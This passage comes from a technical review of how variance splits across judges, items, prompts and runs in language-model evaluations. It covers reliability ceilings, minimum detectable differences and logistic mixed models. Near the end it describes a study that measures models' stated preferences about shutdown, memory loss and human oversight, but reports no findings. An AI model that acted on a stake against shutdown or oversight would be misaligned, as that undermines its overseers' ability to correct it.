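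σ²_δ = σ²_si/n_i + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_sij/(n_i n_j) + σ²_e/(n_i n_j n_r)

Most evaluations use one judge, so n_j = 1. As the number of items grows, the first, third and fourth terms shrink toward zero, but the second stays at σ²_sj. The relative coefficient can therefore never rise above

σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sj)

A judge with a weakness for long answers will favor wordy systems on the thousandth question as much as on the first, and only other judges can balance this out. The formula follows from standard theory, as the study acknowledges. Its contribution is to measure how high the ceiling is:

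| Questions from | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (from the nine) | Judges needed for 0.8 (from the six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| New set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three runs. The nine judges include a weak model, an outdated one and a second copy of another judge from a different provider. The author added these three to study how judges differ and regards the other six, all current models, as a realistic panel. With those six, only MT-Bench stays below 0.8, and its interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes 0.8, so the true value may not be below it. The coefficient therefore means little unless the evaluator also says which judges would have been acceptable.

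The instructions to the judge matter as well. MT-Bench comes with its own instructions, a scale from 1 to 10 and reference answers for some questions. On matched data, using these raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3, at no extra cost per judgment. On the unmatched data, the ceiling was 0.804 and a single judge would have needed 860 items to reach 0.8. With a ceiling of 0.798, no number of items is enough. A difference of 0.006 shouldn't decide whether the target can be reached, so estimates of the required number of items are useless when the target is close to the ceiling.

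The study advises adding judges before items, but its figure of 25 judges for MT-Bench is due as much to the small number of items as to the judges. The published components for MT-Bench are 0.044 for systems and 0.286 for systems × items, so the number of items also limits the coefficient. With 30 items it can't exceed 0.044/(0.044 + 0.286/30) = 0.82, however many judges there are. That maximum is barely above the target, so reaching the target takes many judges. With all 80 of the benchmark's questions, about five judges would be enough.

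With one run per combination, the last two terms of the formula depend only on the total number of judgments. For a fixed total, the sum of the first two is smallest when n_i/n_j = σ²_si/σ²_sj, which for MT-Bench means about ten items per judge. The study's search found nearly the same balance, with 30 items and 4 judges for 120 judgments and 108 items and 10 judges for 1,080. A single run was best at every budget. The calculation ignores the cost of generating the answers, and including it would favor fewer items and more judges.

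### Comparing answers in pairs

The ceiling is much higher when judges compare two answers than when they score one at a time. In the study's smaller experiment, with four judges and a fixed baseline, the ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. One judge was enough for a relative coefficient of 0.93 on 24 items. Some of the increase comes from the choice of systems, which ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, but the ceiling was still between 0.954 and 0.974 without the 2023 models.

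The study concludes that the gap between the two methods is larger than the uncertainty, because even the lower limits of the intervals (0.934 for all systems, 0.824 without the oldest) exceed every ceiling for single scores. But both limits exceed the ceilings only for the nine-judge figures and for MT-Bench. With the six current judges, the other three question sets have ceilings of 0.829, 0.918 and 0.929, all above 0.824. The experiments also used different numbers of systems and judges. Paired comparison probably reduces disagreement between judges, but how much it improves on a good panel with good questions is uncertain.

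It also introduces a new source of error, the order in which the judge sees the answers. The same system's win rate was 8.6 percentage points higher when the judge saw its answer first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. Evaluators can remove this bias by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, which doubles the number of judgments.

### The smallest detectable difference

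A reliability coefficient describes a whole group of systems, while a developer usually wants to know whether one particular difference is real. If two systems answer the same questions for the same judges, the general difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the judges cancel out. Each average still has a relative error variance of σ²_δ, so their difference has a variance of 2σ²_δ. *Ask Which, Not How Good* defines the *minimum detectable difference* as

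MDD = 1.96 √(2σ²_δ)

For two learning rates in the example, σ²_δ is 7/4 and the MDD is 3.7 points. With so little data, the factor should be 2.45 instead of 1.96, which raises the MDD to 4.6 points, still less than the 6-point gap between settings A and B. The MDD doesn't depend on the system component, σ²_s, which is hard to estimate from a few dozen systems. In the study, the margin of error was about 7% for the MDD and more than 100% for σ²_s.

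With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of items, the MDD ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points on the five-point scale. The author then collected improvements from published papers, and the 60 that could be converted to this scale had a median of 0.28 points. Most came from tests that the study hadn't measured, so the only direct comparison is for the 17 improvements on MT-Bench. Their median was 0.17 points, and all 17 were below the benchmark's MDD of 0.54 for 80 items. For paired comparisons, the median of 53 published differences in win rates was 7 percentage points, and 37 of them were below an MDD of about 10 percentage points.

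The 17 improvements may still be real. The MDD allows for a change of judge, but a paper might claim only that its system does better according to the judge it used. Treating the judge as fixed removes σ²_sj from the error, and the published components then give an MDD of about 0.25 for 80 items. The median improvement would still be below this, but some of the larger ones might exceed it. The formula also treats the two systems as independent draws from the 42 in the study. A new method and its baseline are often similar, and do well on the same questions and with the same judges, so the true MDD for such a pair is probably lower.

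The MDD understates the difference that an evaluation can reliably detect. A true difference equal to the MDD would reach statistical significance only half the time. For detection 80% of the time, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

Evaluators usually compute confidence intervals by resampling only the items, which ignores variation from the judge. In the study, this gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points for differences whose minimum detectable difference (MDD) was 0.58 to 1.24. Neighboring systems near the top of a ranking differed by about 0.01 points on average, and a single judge would put them in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, which is close to chance.

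### Reliable but wrong

A high coefficient means that the scores would be similar under other conditions, but they can still measure the wrong thing. Riezler and Hagmann's neural network for the liver score is a clear example. Doctors assign this score by looking up the blood level of bilirubin in a table, where a level up to 1.2 gives a score of 0 and a level above 11.9 gives a 4. A network given the bilirubin level as input therefore only has to learn the table. The network was right for 98.1% of the measurement points, and φ was 98.5% across 27 versions, because even a badly tuned network could learn such a simple rule. Without bilirubin, φ fell to 70.5%.

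The first network has excellent reliability, but it is useless for patients whose bilirubin nobody has measured and unnecessary for everyone else. Riezler and Hagmann exposed the problem by training an interpretable model to imitate the network's predictions. The other measurements seemed to matter a great deal when this model lacked bilirubin, but they contributed nothing to its predictions once bilirubin was included.

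Judges can share a mistake in the same way. The simulated models in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* gave longer responses higher ratings than human raters did, by 0.23 points for each standard deviation of length. Because all the models had this bias, it increased the differences between responses and counted as signal. The average rating over four prompts and three models had a relative coefficient of 0.93 and a correlation of 0.88 with the human ratings. The bias was not visible in either figure, only in a comparison of response length with the difference between model and human ratings.

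*Ask Which, Not How Good* measured both qualities on SummEval, a collection of summaries that human experts had also rated. Going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised the relative coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. Kendall's tau between the judges' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped improving before the design reached nine judges and 50 items.

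A low coefficient can also be misleading about accuracy. The scores Zhu's judge gave to science answers determined which answers passed, and with pass marks between four and seven points, 90% to 96% of these decisions were right. Yet a version of the absolute coefficient designed for pass marks was only 0.52 to 0.74, and even for the correct verdicts it was 0.54 to 0.68. Zhu therefore recommends also computing any such coefficient on a set of known correct verdicts, and separately reporting how often the judge accepts a missing point or rejects one that is there. No reliability coefficient could have revealed that this judge was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the missing points and rejecting 0.1% of those present.

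## Scores that are right or wrong

Many benchmarks score an answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The residuals then can't follow a normal distribution, and their variance can't be the same for every question. The variance is zero for a question that a model always answers correctly and largest for one that it answers correctly half the time.

### Splitting the variance of a binary score

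Suppose a model answers item i correctly with probability p_i. A score Y of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so over repeated runs both Y and Y² average p_i. The variance within the item is therefore p_i − p_i², or p_i(1 − p_i). Scores also vary because the probabilities differ between items. Together these make up the total:

Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

where E is the average over items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance.

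If half the items in a benchmark have p = 0.9 and the other half have p = 0.5, the average accuracy is 0.7. Every item is 0.2 away from that average, so the variance between items is 0.04. The variance within items is 0.09 for the easy half and 0.25 for the hard half, which averages to 0.17. The total variance is therefore 0.21, and differences between items account for 19% of it.

That total is 0.7 × 0.3 for any benchmark with an accuracy of 70%. All of the variance would be within items if every item had p = 0.7, and between items if the model always solved 70% of the items and always failed the rest. One run of one model can't distinguish these cases, because each produces 70% ones and 30% zeros. Wang objects to the unpaired standard errors in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models for the same reason, since they only restate the accuracy.

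Over five runs, the item averages in the example have an expected variance of 0.04 + 0.17/5 = 0.074, almost twice the true component of 0.04. As in the ANOVA, the analyst has to subtract the excess, which is a fifth of the within-item variance. Wang tested this correction on differences between models, using 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times. Without the correction, estimates from five answers per problem were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

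Item-level scores also give a much better estimate of run-to-run noise than the averages of whole runs. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, the estimate based on the five averages had about 500 times the variance of the item-level estimate. This advantage depends on each answer being an independent draw, so it disappears for training seeds, which affect many items at once.

### What happens when a model improves

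The within-item variance depends on the probabilities, so the components change with accuracy. To follow the change, it helps to use *odds*, the probability of a right answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The easy items in the example have odds of 9 to 1 and the hard ones 1 to 1. Their natural logarithms, the *log-odds*, are 2.2 and 0. Suppose a better model raises the log-odds of every item by the same amount:

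| Change in log-odds | Easy items | Hard items | Accuracy | Between items | Within items | Items' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | 52% | 0.062 | 0.187 | 25% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 0.040 | 0.170 | 19% |
| +1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 85% | 0.013 | 0.117 | 10% |
| +2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 93% | 0.003 | 0.060 | 4% |

Every row has the same items, and the odds of a correct answer are always nine times as high on an easy item as on a hard one. Yet the item component in the bottom row is about a twentieth of the one in the top row. The effects of settings shrink too. A prompt that adds 1 to the log-odds raises the accuracy of the weakest model in the table by 18 percentage points, but that of the model at 85% by only 9. A strong model that seems insensitive to prompts may just have little room to improve.

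Interactions also depend on the scale. Going from the second row to the third adds 6 points on the easy items and 23 on the hard ones. A linear model would have an interaction between item and setting, but there is none on the log-odds scale. Both descriptions are valid, and the linear one is useful to someone who cares about the number of correct answers because it shows that the gain is mostly on hard items.

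Real models don't improve so evenly. Wang found that the item probabilities roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's accuracy, which puts most items near 0 or 1. For any beta distribution with parameters a and b, items account for 1/(a + b + 1) of the variance, which is half here because a + b = 1. In Wang's data, a + b tended to fall as accuracy rose, so the items' share rose, the opposite of what the table shows. Wang pooled the answers of models with similar accuracy, which evens out the probabilities, so the share for a single model may be higher.

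### The logistic mixed model

A *logistic mixed model* adds up the effects on the log-odds scale:

log[p_ij/(1 − p_ij)] = μ + b_i + c_j

Here b_i is the effect of item i and c_j is the effect of setting j, drawn from normal distributions with variances τ²_s and τ²_r respectively. The lme4 command is `glmer(correct ~ 1 + (1 | item) + (1 | setting), family = binomial)`. In this model, probabilities stay between 0 and 1 for effects of any size.

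The equation has no residual, because the randomness comes from drawing a 0 or a 1 with the given probability. To compute a share of the variance, analysts imagine a continuous quantity behind each answer, and the answer is right when

μ + b_i + c_j + e > 0

If e follows the standard logistic distribution, this gives the same probabilities as before. That distribution has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so on this *latent* scale the items' share is

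τ²_s / (τ²_s + τ²_r + π²/3)

In the two-group example, the item effects lie 1.1 above and below their mean, so τ²_s is 1.21 and the share is 1.21/(1.21 + 3.29) = 27%. The share is the same in every row of the table, which makes this scale useful for comparing models of different strength.

But the latent residual of 3.29 is a convention that fixes the unit of measurement, so it stays the same however noisy the answers are. If each question has two possible one-word answers, halving the temperature doubles all the log-odds. The answers become more consistent, but this shows up in the item component, which quadruples to 4.83 and raises the items' share to 59%. A change in a latent component may therefore come from the noise rather than the items.

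Evaluators mostly use these models to compare conditions. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates variants of mathematics word problems from templates. The paper's model has a fixed effect for original versus variant and a random effect for each template, since answers to problems from the same template aren't independent. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) studies how much hints influence reasoning models, and uses a random effect to separate differences between questions from random variation among repeated answers to the same question.

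A logistic mixed model is harder to fit than a linear one, because its likelihood contains an integral with no exact formula and lme4 offers no REML for it. Browne, Subramanian and colleagues (2005), in *Variance partitioning in multilevel logistic models that exhibit overdispersion*, warn that older quasi-likelihood approximations underestimate the variances. In their analysis of literacy in India, these approximations gave variance shares that were much too low compared with a Bayesian fit. Nakagawa, Johnson and Schielzeth (2017), in *The coefficient of determination R2 and intra-class correlation coefficient*, recommend fitting such models in more than one package, because packages agree less often on their results than they do for linear models.

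### Converting between the scales

A share on the latent scale generally differs from the share of the variance in the scores. For small effects, the score share can be approximated by replacing the residual variance π²/3 with 1/[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of a correct answer on an average item. In the example, the average log-odds is 1.1, so p = 0.75 and the new residual variance is 5.33. The share becomes 1.21/(1.21 + 5.33) = 18%, close to the true 19%.

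Since 1/[p(1 − p)] is never below 4, this approximation always gives a smaller share than the latent formula. Nakagawa and colleagues state the reverse in one sentence of their paper, but their worked example is correct. In simulated data on beetle color, populations accounted for 22.6% of the variance on the latent scale and 19.5% with the approximation.

The approximation fails when items differ a lot. If the average item has p = 0.5 and the item effects have a standard deviation of 3, many items are almost always answered correctly or almost always answered incorrectly. The latent share is then 73% and the approximation gives 69%, but the true share on the score scale is 54%.

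Simulation avoids this error. Goldstein, Browne and Rasbash (2002), in *Partitioning variation in multilevel models*, draw several thousand random effects from the fitted distribution and turn each into a probability p. The variance of these probabilities is the between-item component, and the average of p(1 − p) is the within-item component. With several factors, the analyst draws many setting effects for each item effect and averages the probabilities for each item before taking the variance across items. de Villemereuil, Schielzeth and colleagues (2016), in *General Methods for Evolutionary Quantitative Genetic Inference from Generalized Mixed Models*, obtain the same quantities by numerical integration. They also point out that fixed and random effects are separate on the latent scale but not on the score scale. If settings are fixed, each setting has its own item component.

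Readers of published shares need to know which scale the analyst used. According to *Intracluster correlation coefficients in the Greater Mekong Subregion*, a paper on malaria trials, most software reports shares on the latent scale, although this scale suits only outcomes with a real underlying continuum. A pass mark on an exam has such a continuum, but one is harder to defend for a multiple-choice answer. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI feedback in a programming course, avoids the problem by reporting standard deviations on the model's own scale instead of percentages. In the two-group example, the standard deviation of 1.1 means that an item's odds are typically three times higher or lower than average.

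### When a linear model is good enough

Neither the formula for Var(Y) nor the balanced ANOVA assumes normal distributions or constant variance. If every item has the same number of independent runs, the ANOVA estimators are unbiased for the example's components, 0.04 and 0.17. A linear model is therefore a sound choice for estimating components in terms of accuracy, averaged over the whole benchmark. The choice between a linear and a logistic model may matter little in practice. For MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that the items' share was 72.2% with a linear model and 71.4% with a logistic one.

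Goldstein and colleagues consider the linear model acceptable when the probabilities aren't extreme. For p between 0.2 and 0.8, p(1 − p) only ranges from 0.16 to 0.25. They compared the methods using data on whether 800 people preferred the Conservatives in the 1983 British election. Variance between groups of voters made up 3.4% of the total by simulation, 3.6% with a linear model and 4.1% on the latent scale.

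The linear model did badly for left-wing voters with a 7.6% chance of preferring the Conservatives. It gave a variance share of 2.6%, against 1.1% by simulation, because it applies the same two variances to every voter. An evaluator would make the same mistake by applying components estimated from a whole benchmark to its hardest section. As with other non-normal data, the usual confidence intervals for the components are also suspect.

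### NIST's analysis of 22 language models

In February 2026, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues), which recommends logistic and similar mixed models to AI evaluators. Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

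Their distinction between benchmark accuracy, on exactly these questions, and generalized accuracy, on all similar questions, corresponds to the two terms of the variance. With n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average is E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nK) for benchmark accuracy. For generalized accuracy, we add Var(p_i)/n, because other questions could have been drawn. For 200 questions like those in the example, the 95% margins in percentage points are:

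| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±5.7 | ±6.4 |
| 5 | ±2.6 | ±3.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±2.8 |

The usual method divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, which gives ±6.4. NIST reports that on GPQA-Diamond this method produced intervals much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats the questions as a random sample when they are fixed. For generalized accuracy, its intervals were valid but the widest of the three methods compared. Averaging several runs per question gave narrower intervals, and the mixed model gave the narrowest, with similar estimates of accuracy.

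The extra precision comes from additional assumptions, such as that question difficulty is normally distributed. Wang found many items near 0 or 1, so evaluators should check this assumption before relying on the narrower intervals. NIST notes that the models offer some ways to check it.

NIST's table problems and logic problems, which had the same average accuracy but different patterns of variation, both come from BIG-Bench Hard. For a single model with 83% accuracy, the total variance on either task is 0.83 × 0.17 ≈ 0.14. The table problems have more variance between questions, so they must have less within questions, and the two differences are a single finding. The link is weaker for 22 models because differences between models account for some of the total variance.

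The predicted question effects showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to these effects, so either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are unreliable.

### Small samples

Tests of AI agents can cost hundreds of dollars per task, so evaluators may have only a few attempts to analyse. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes Bayesian versions of these models for such cases, including evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. The models shrink the estimate for each task or subject area toward those for related ones, so estimates based on few scores also use information from the rest of the data.

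The drawback is that the results depend on prior distributions, which matters more for variance components than for success rates. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. These rates are 1.8 apart in log-odds, so the standard deviation between the two areas is about 1.3. But the prior gives a 95% probability that it is below 0.2, and two areas are too few to outweigh this. The estimated standard deviation would be roughly 0.35. The prior hardly affects the two success rates, because they are estimated from thousands of answers. Estimating the variance between areas requires a much wider prior, and preferably more areas.

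Luettgau and colleagues also analyzed GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI assistants, with four language models, several levels of reasoning effort and ten attempts per task. For most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. They found that a *beta-binomial* model, which draws the success probability from a beta distribution, fitted these data better than an ordinary binomial model, and they recommend it for tests of agents.

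The beta-binomial model may fit better only because different language models succeed on different tasks. The binomial model had a random effect for each task but no interaction between tasks and language models. The beta-binomial gives every combination of task, language model and effort its own probability, which works much like an interaction. Browne and colleagues describe another way to allow for such extra variation, which is to add a normal random effect for each combination. Comparing the beta-binomial with that model would show whether the beta distribution itself affects the fit.

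### Ordinal and bounded scores

For grades such as "wrong", "partly right" and "right", the model places several thresholds on the latent scale instead of one, and the grade depends on which thresholds the answer passes. *Sufficient Sample Size and Power in Multilevel Ordinal Logistic Regression Models* uses the same residual of π²/3 and the same formula for shares. *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, a talk about grading three language models on a three-level scale, argues that existing models of this family can handle nearly all such evaluations. A linear model assumes that the step from "wrong" to "partly right" is as large as the step from "partly right" to "right". This assumption may be acceptable on a scale with many levels but is risky with three.

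When scores have fixed limits, their mean limits their variance. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and average m, their variance can't exceed m(1 − m), and it reaches this limit only when every score is 0 or 1. An evaluator can get such scores by recording the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, if both kinds of score have the same expected value for an item, the probabilities vary no more than the binary scores do. Its simulations also use a variance that shrinks near 0 and 1.

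The same limit applies to judges' ratings. On a scale from 0 to 5, the variance can be as high as 6.25 when the ratings average 2.5, but no higher than 0.96 when they average 4.8. When most answers are rated near the top, all the variance components must be small, and they reflect mainly the few answers rated lower. In the safety benchmark that Messing analyzed, 94% of the ratings were "safe", and the variance came mostly from the borderline cases in the remaining 6%.

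A logistic model can't recover differences that a floor or ceiling has hidden. If a language model fails a question in all ten attempts, its log-odds of success could be −4 or −40. The estimate then depends largely on the assumed normal distribution, and so does the latent item component. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* therefore repeats its analysis using only the cases where the model gave the answer in question between 10% and 90% of the time without a hint. This kept 583 of 800 cases for Qwen, one of the language models tested.

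## What the method has found in language-model evaluations

In evaluations of language models, the settings are usually prompts, judges, repeated runs or measuring instruments. Published estimates of how much each contributes to the variance differ widely. For prompts, they range from less than 0.5% on a safety benchmark to about half in a study of typos and rephrasings. Real differences between tasks explain some of this range, but much of it depends on which variance each study divides up.

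### One score or an average

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five language models answer the 80 questions of MT-Bench ten times each. The same five models then judged every answer on a scale from 1 to 10. For each answering model separately, a crossed ANOVA gave components for questions, repeated answers and judges, plus a residual that includes all interactions with judges. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

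| Source | Component | Share of one score's variance | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.634 | 39.3% | 2.2% |
| Repeated answers | 0.076 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| Judges | 0.339 | 21.0% | 95.5% |
| Residual | 0.564 | 35.0% | 2.0% |

The last column applies to the benchmark's usual design, with one answer per question and one judge. Averaging over 80 questions divides every component by 80 except the one for judges, because the same judge marks all the questions. Across the five models, judges accounted for 18–29% of the variance of a single score and 95–97% of the variance of the 80-question average.

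These percentages describe a model's absolute score. If one judge scores all five models, the judge's strictness cancels when we compare them. The published averages imply that strictness makes up about three fifths of the judge variance, and preferences for particular models make up the rest. Those preferences typically shift a model's average by about 0.45 points, while the three best models are within 0.14 points of one another. Three different models came first, depending on the judge.

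Zhu and colleagues propose assigning judges to answers in rotation, so that each judge marks an equal share and differences in strictness cancel. This requires no more judgments than using a single judge. With five judgments per question, rotation gave 27–40% less variance than picking a judge at random for each answer. Rotation and the full panel of five judges ranked different models first in 20% of repetitions, compared with 51% for a single judge and the panel. Because the full panel is the reference, the experiment can't detect a bias that all five judges share.

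Judge effects also depend on the task. On MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health conversations, the 50 scenarios differed little in difficulty, and judges accounted for 32–73% of the variance of a single score. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval, so a correction for strictness estimated on one benchmark would not carry over to another.

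### Judges on a safety benchmark, questions on MMLU

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* breaks down the variance of an average throughout. Messing fits a linear mixed model by REML, with separate terms for the two-way interactions, and then divides each variance component by the number of levels the evaluation averages over. Messing's formula for the average counts differences between items as error, so the object of measurement is the overall average, although *Ask Which, Not How Good* classifies the study as one that measures items.

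In the safety application, three models judged 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of response safety in areas such as hate speech and violent crime. Differences in the judges' general strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating. Differences between responses within a hazard category contributed 20.8%, the interaction of responses and judges 16.7%, and the interaction of prompts and judges 12.4%. The general effect of prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. The three terms that involve judges total 73%, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one judge.

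The 43.8% applies to the average, and strictness explains much less of the disagreement about single responses. Averaging divided the strictness component by only 3, the number of judges, but divided the interaction of responses and judges by 423 (141 × 3). Undoing these divisions makes the interaction more than 50 times as large as the strictness component, which then accounts for at most about 1% of the variance of a single rating. The interaction therefore matters more to a developer who wants to filter individual unsafe responses, and strictness matters more if the developer publishes an average.

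Messing compared the costs of 360 possible designs. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The full experiment, with five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions, would cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. Using more judges and fewer responses would reduce the standard error by 9% within the original budget.

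MMLU is scored with an answer key instead of judges. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. Differences between questions within subject categories accounted for 72.2% of the variance of the average, differences between categories for 7.7%, the interaction of questions and models for 10.5%, and differences between models for 6.7%. All the terms that involve prompts together accounted for 2.7%.

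He then simulated ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls. Asking each question three times with one prompt produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of an allocation based on the variance components, which adds questions first and then prompts. Asking each question once did well until the 200 questions ran out. Its error then stayed the same, while the allocation that added prompts eventually reached half that error. The advantage of adding prompts depends on the small pool, since MMLU has thousands of other questions that a developer could use the same calls to ask.

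### When more data makes an interval worse

A confidence interval that ignores variation between judges and prompts becomes less reliable as the test set grows. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Three models each judged every match with five prompts, giving 15 combinations of judge and prompt. Messing calculated the usual 95% interval from one combination and checked how often it contained the average over all 15. It did so about 95% of the time with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

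More matches narrow the interval around the average for one judge and one prompt, but they don't reduce the difference between that average and the target. If the errors are roughly normal, 78% coverage means they were typically 1.6 times the standard error. With 20,000 matches, coverage would fall below 40%. Messing's corrected intervals contained the target at least 95% of the time at every size.

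Averaging over judges and prompts also brought individual verdicts closer to the human votes. Agreement rose from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers on a five-point scale, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared two answers directly.

Developers can exploit the same variation by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch. The best of 27 equally good versions will score about two standard deviations above their average by luck alone. Messing projects the expected gain on the site's Elo rating scale, given the number of votes a typical model has at launch. The gain is 10 points with human voters, 41 with a single judge and prompt, and 7 when scores are averaged over three judges and five prompts. For the 41-point gain, Messing assumes that the developer can also choose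 the judge and the prompt, which a leaderboard could prevent by fixing both.

For AI agents, Messing counts the *harness*, the program that supplies the instructions and tools, as a kind of prompt. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks. Its published intervals account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they don't overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighboring models. Messing's intervals also account for variation across tasks and harnesses, and they overlap for all 16 pairs. The interaction between models and harnesses had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The wider intervals are suitable for claims about a model in general, but someone using the leaderboard's own harness can leave that interaction out of the calculation.

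### Why estimates for prompts disagree

The largest share for prompts in a study of output quality comes from Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 language models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs per combination. An automatic system rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers also counted them. REML gave these shares of the variance of a single response:

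| Source | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompts | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Models × prompts | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The two columns come from the same responses, so the share of variance due to prompts depends heavily on what the researcher measures. It also depends on which prompts the researcher chooses. Only four of the ten prompts made small changes to the basic instruction, such as spelling mistakes or a different order. Others told the model to adopt a creative persona, reason step by step or avoid generic ideas. The 36.4% therefore mostly describes how well instructions can steer a model. A user who only rewords a request would probably see much less variation.

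Haase and colleagues give an interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for this share. They resampled runs while keeping the same models and prompts, so the interval doesn't account for how the share might change with other prompts. With only ten prompts, the component for a wider population of prompts could easily be half or three times the estimate. The experiment also used only one object, a plastic bottle, so it has no item component, and the best prompt might be different for another object, such as a brick.

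*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, extra spaces, quotation marks, irrelevant context and paraphrases to questions from eight benchmarks, while keeping the correct answers the same. For each model and benchmark, it divided the variance of the right-or-wrong scores into variance between questions and variance between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Applying a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

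On MMLU, Romanou and colleagues found that differences between versions of a question made up more than half of the total variance, while Messing attributed only 2.7% to prompts on the same benchmark. The main reason for the gap is that Romanou and colleagues treat versions as nested within questions. Their between-version component therefore combines the general effect of a typo, the interaction between typos and questions, and, because they ran each version only once, the noise between runs. They call it an upper bound on the effect of the prompt for this reason.

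Averaging explains much of the remaining difference. Suppose half of the variance lies within questions and each change affects every question independently. Averaging over four versions of each question then cuts the within-question variance to a quarter, which is 20% of the variance that remains. Messing's four wordings were also much milder changes than typos and merged words, and he tested different models.

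Romanou and colleagues suggest that the large within-question share of variance on MMLU and GPQA reflects saturation, with models now so similar in knowledge that robustness separates them. Guessing could produce the same pattern, because if a weak model guesses among four options and its guess changes with each version of a question, all the variance is within questions. This explanation seems at least as likely for the smaller models on GPQA.

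### How much repeated runs matter

Variation between repeated runs contributed almost nothing to the variance of Messing's averages, and Zhou and colleagues found that repeating runs did little to improve the precision of scores on programming problems. But Wang recommends averaging over runs to detect much smaller differences between models. The advice differs because Wang studies the difference between two models on the same questions.

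When models are compared on the same questions, the choice of questions affects the result only through the interaction between questions and models. Similar models tend to succeed on the same questions, so this interaction is often small and noise between runs is the larger source of error. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the runs. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model that were trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks.

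Wang illustrates the benefit with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. These are the smallest significant differences between two models with an accuracy of about 50%:

| Analysis | Difference needed |
|---|---|
| Independent samples, one run | 11 points |
| Independent samples, averaged runs | 8 points |
| Same questions, one run | 8 points |
| Same questions, averaged runs | 2–4 points |

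Neither step achieves much alone because each leaves the other source of variation in place.

The shares of variance from questions and from runs also depend on the sampling temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the choice of questions contributed more at a temperature of 0.2 and the runs contributed more at 0.8, while the total variance hardly changed. A published share for runs therefore applies only at similar temperatures.

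### Preferences measured with five instruments

A prompt change can be large enough to amount to a different measuring instrument. Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI systems use several kinds of question to measure what models prefer, and their conclusions conflict. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, presented the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, loss of memory and human oversight, to eight models through five instruments, five times each. In one instrument, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. Two instruments raised the intensity of an outcome until the model stopped accepting it in exchange for points. In the last, the model gave a rate of exchange.

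Three models returned too few usable scores, so the ANOVA covers only the other five. Hung standardized the scores for each model and instrument, which fixes the components for models, instruments and their interaction at zero. The other shares of the variance of a single score are:

| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | 17.9% |
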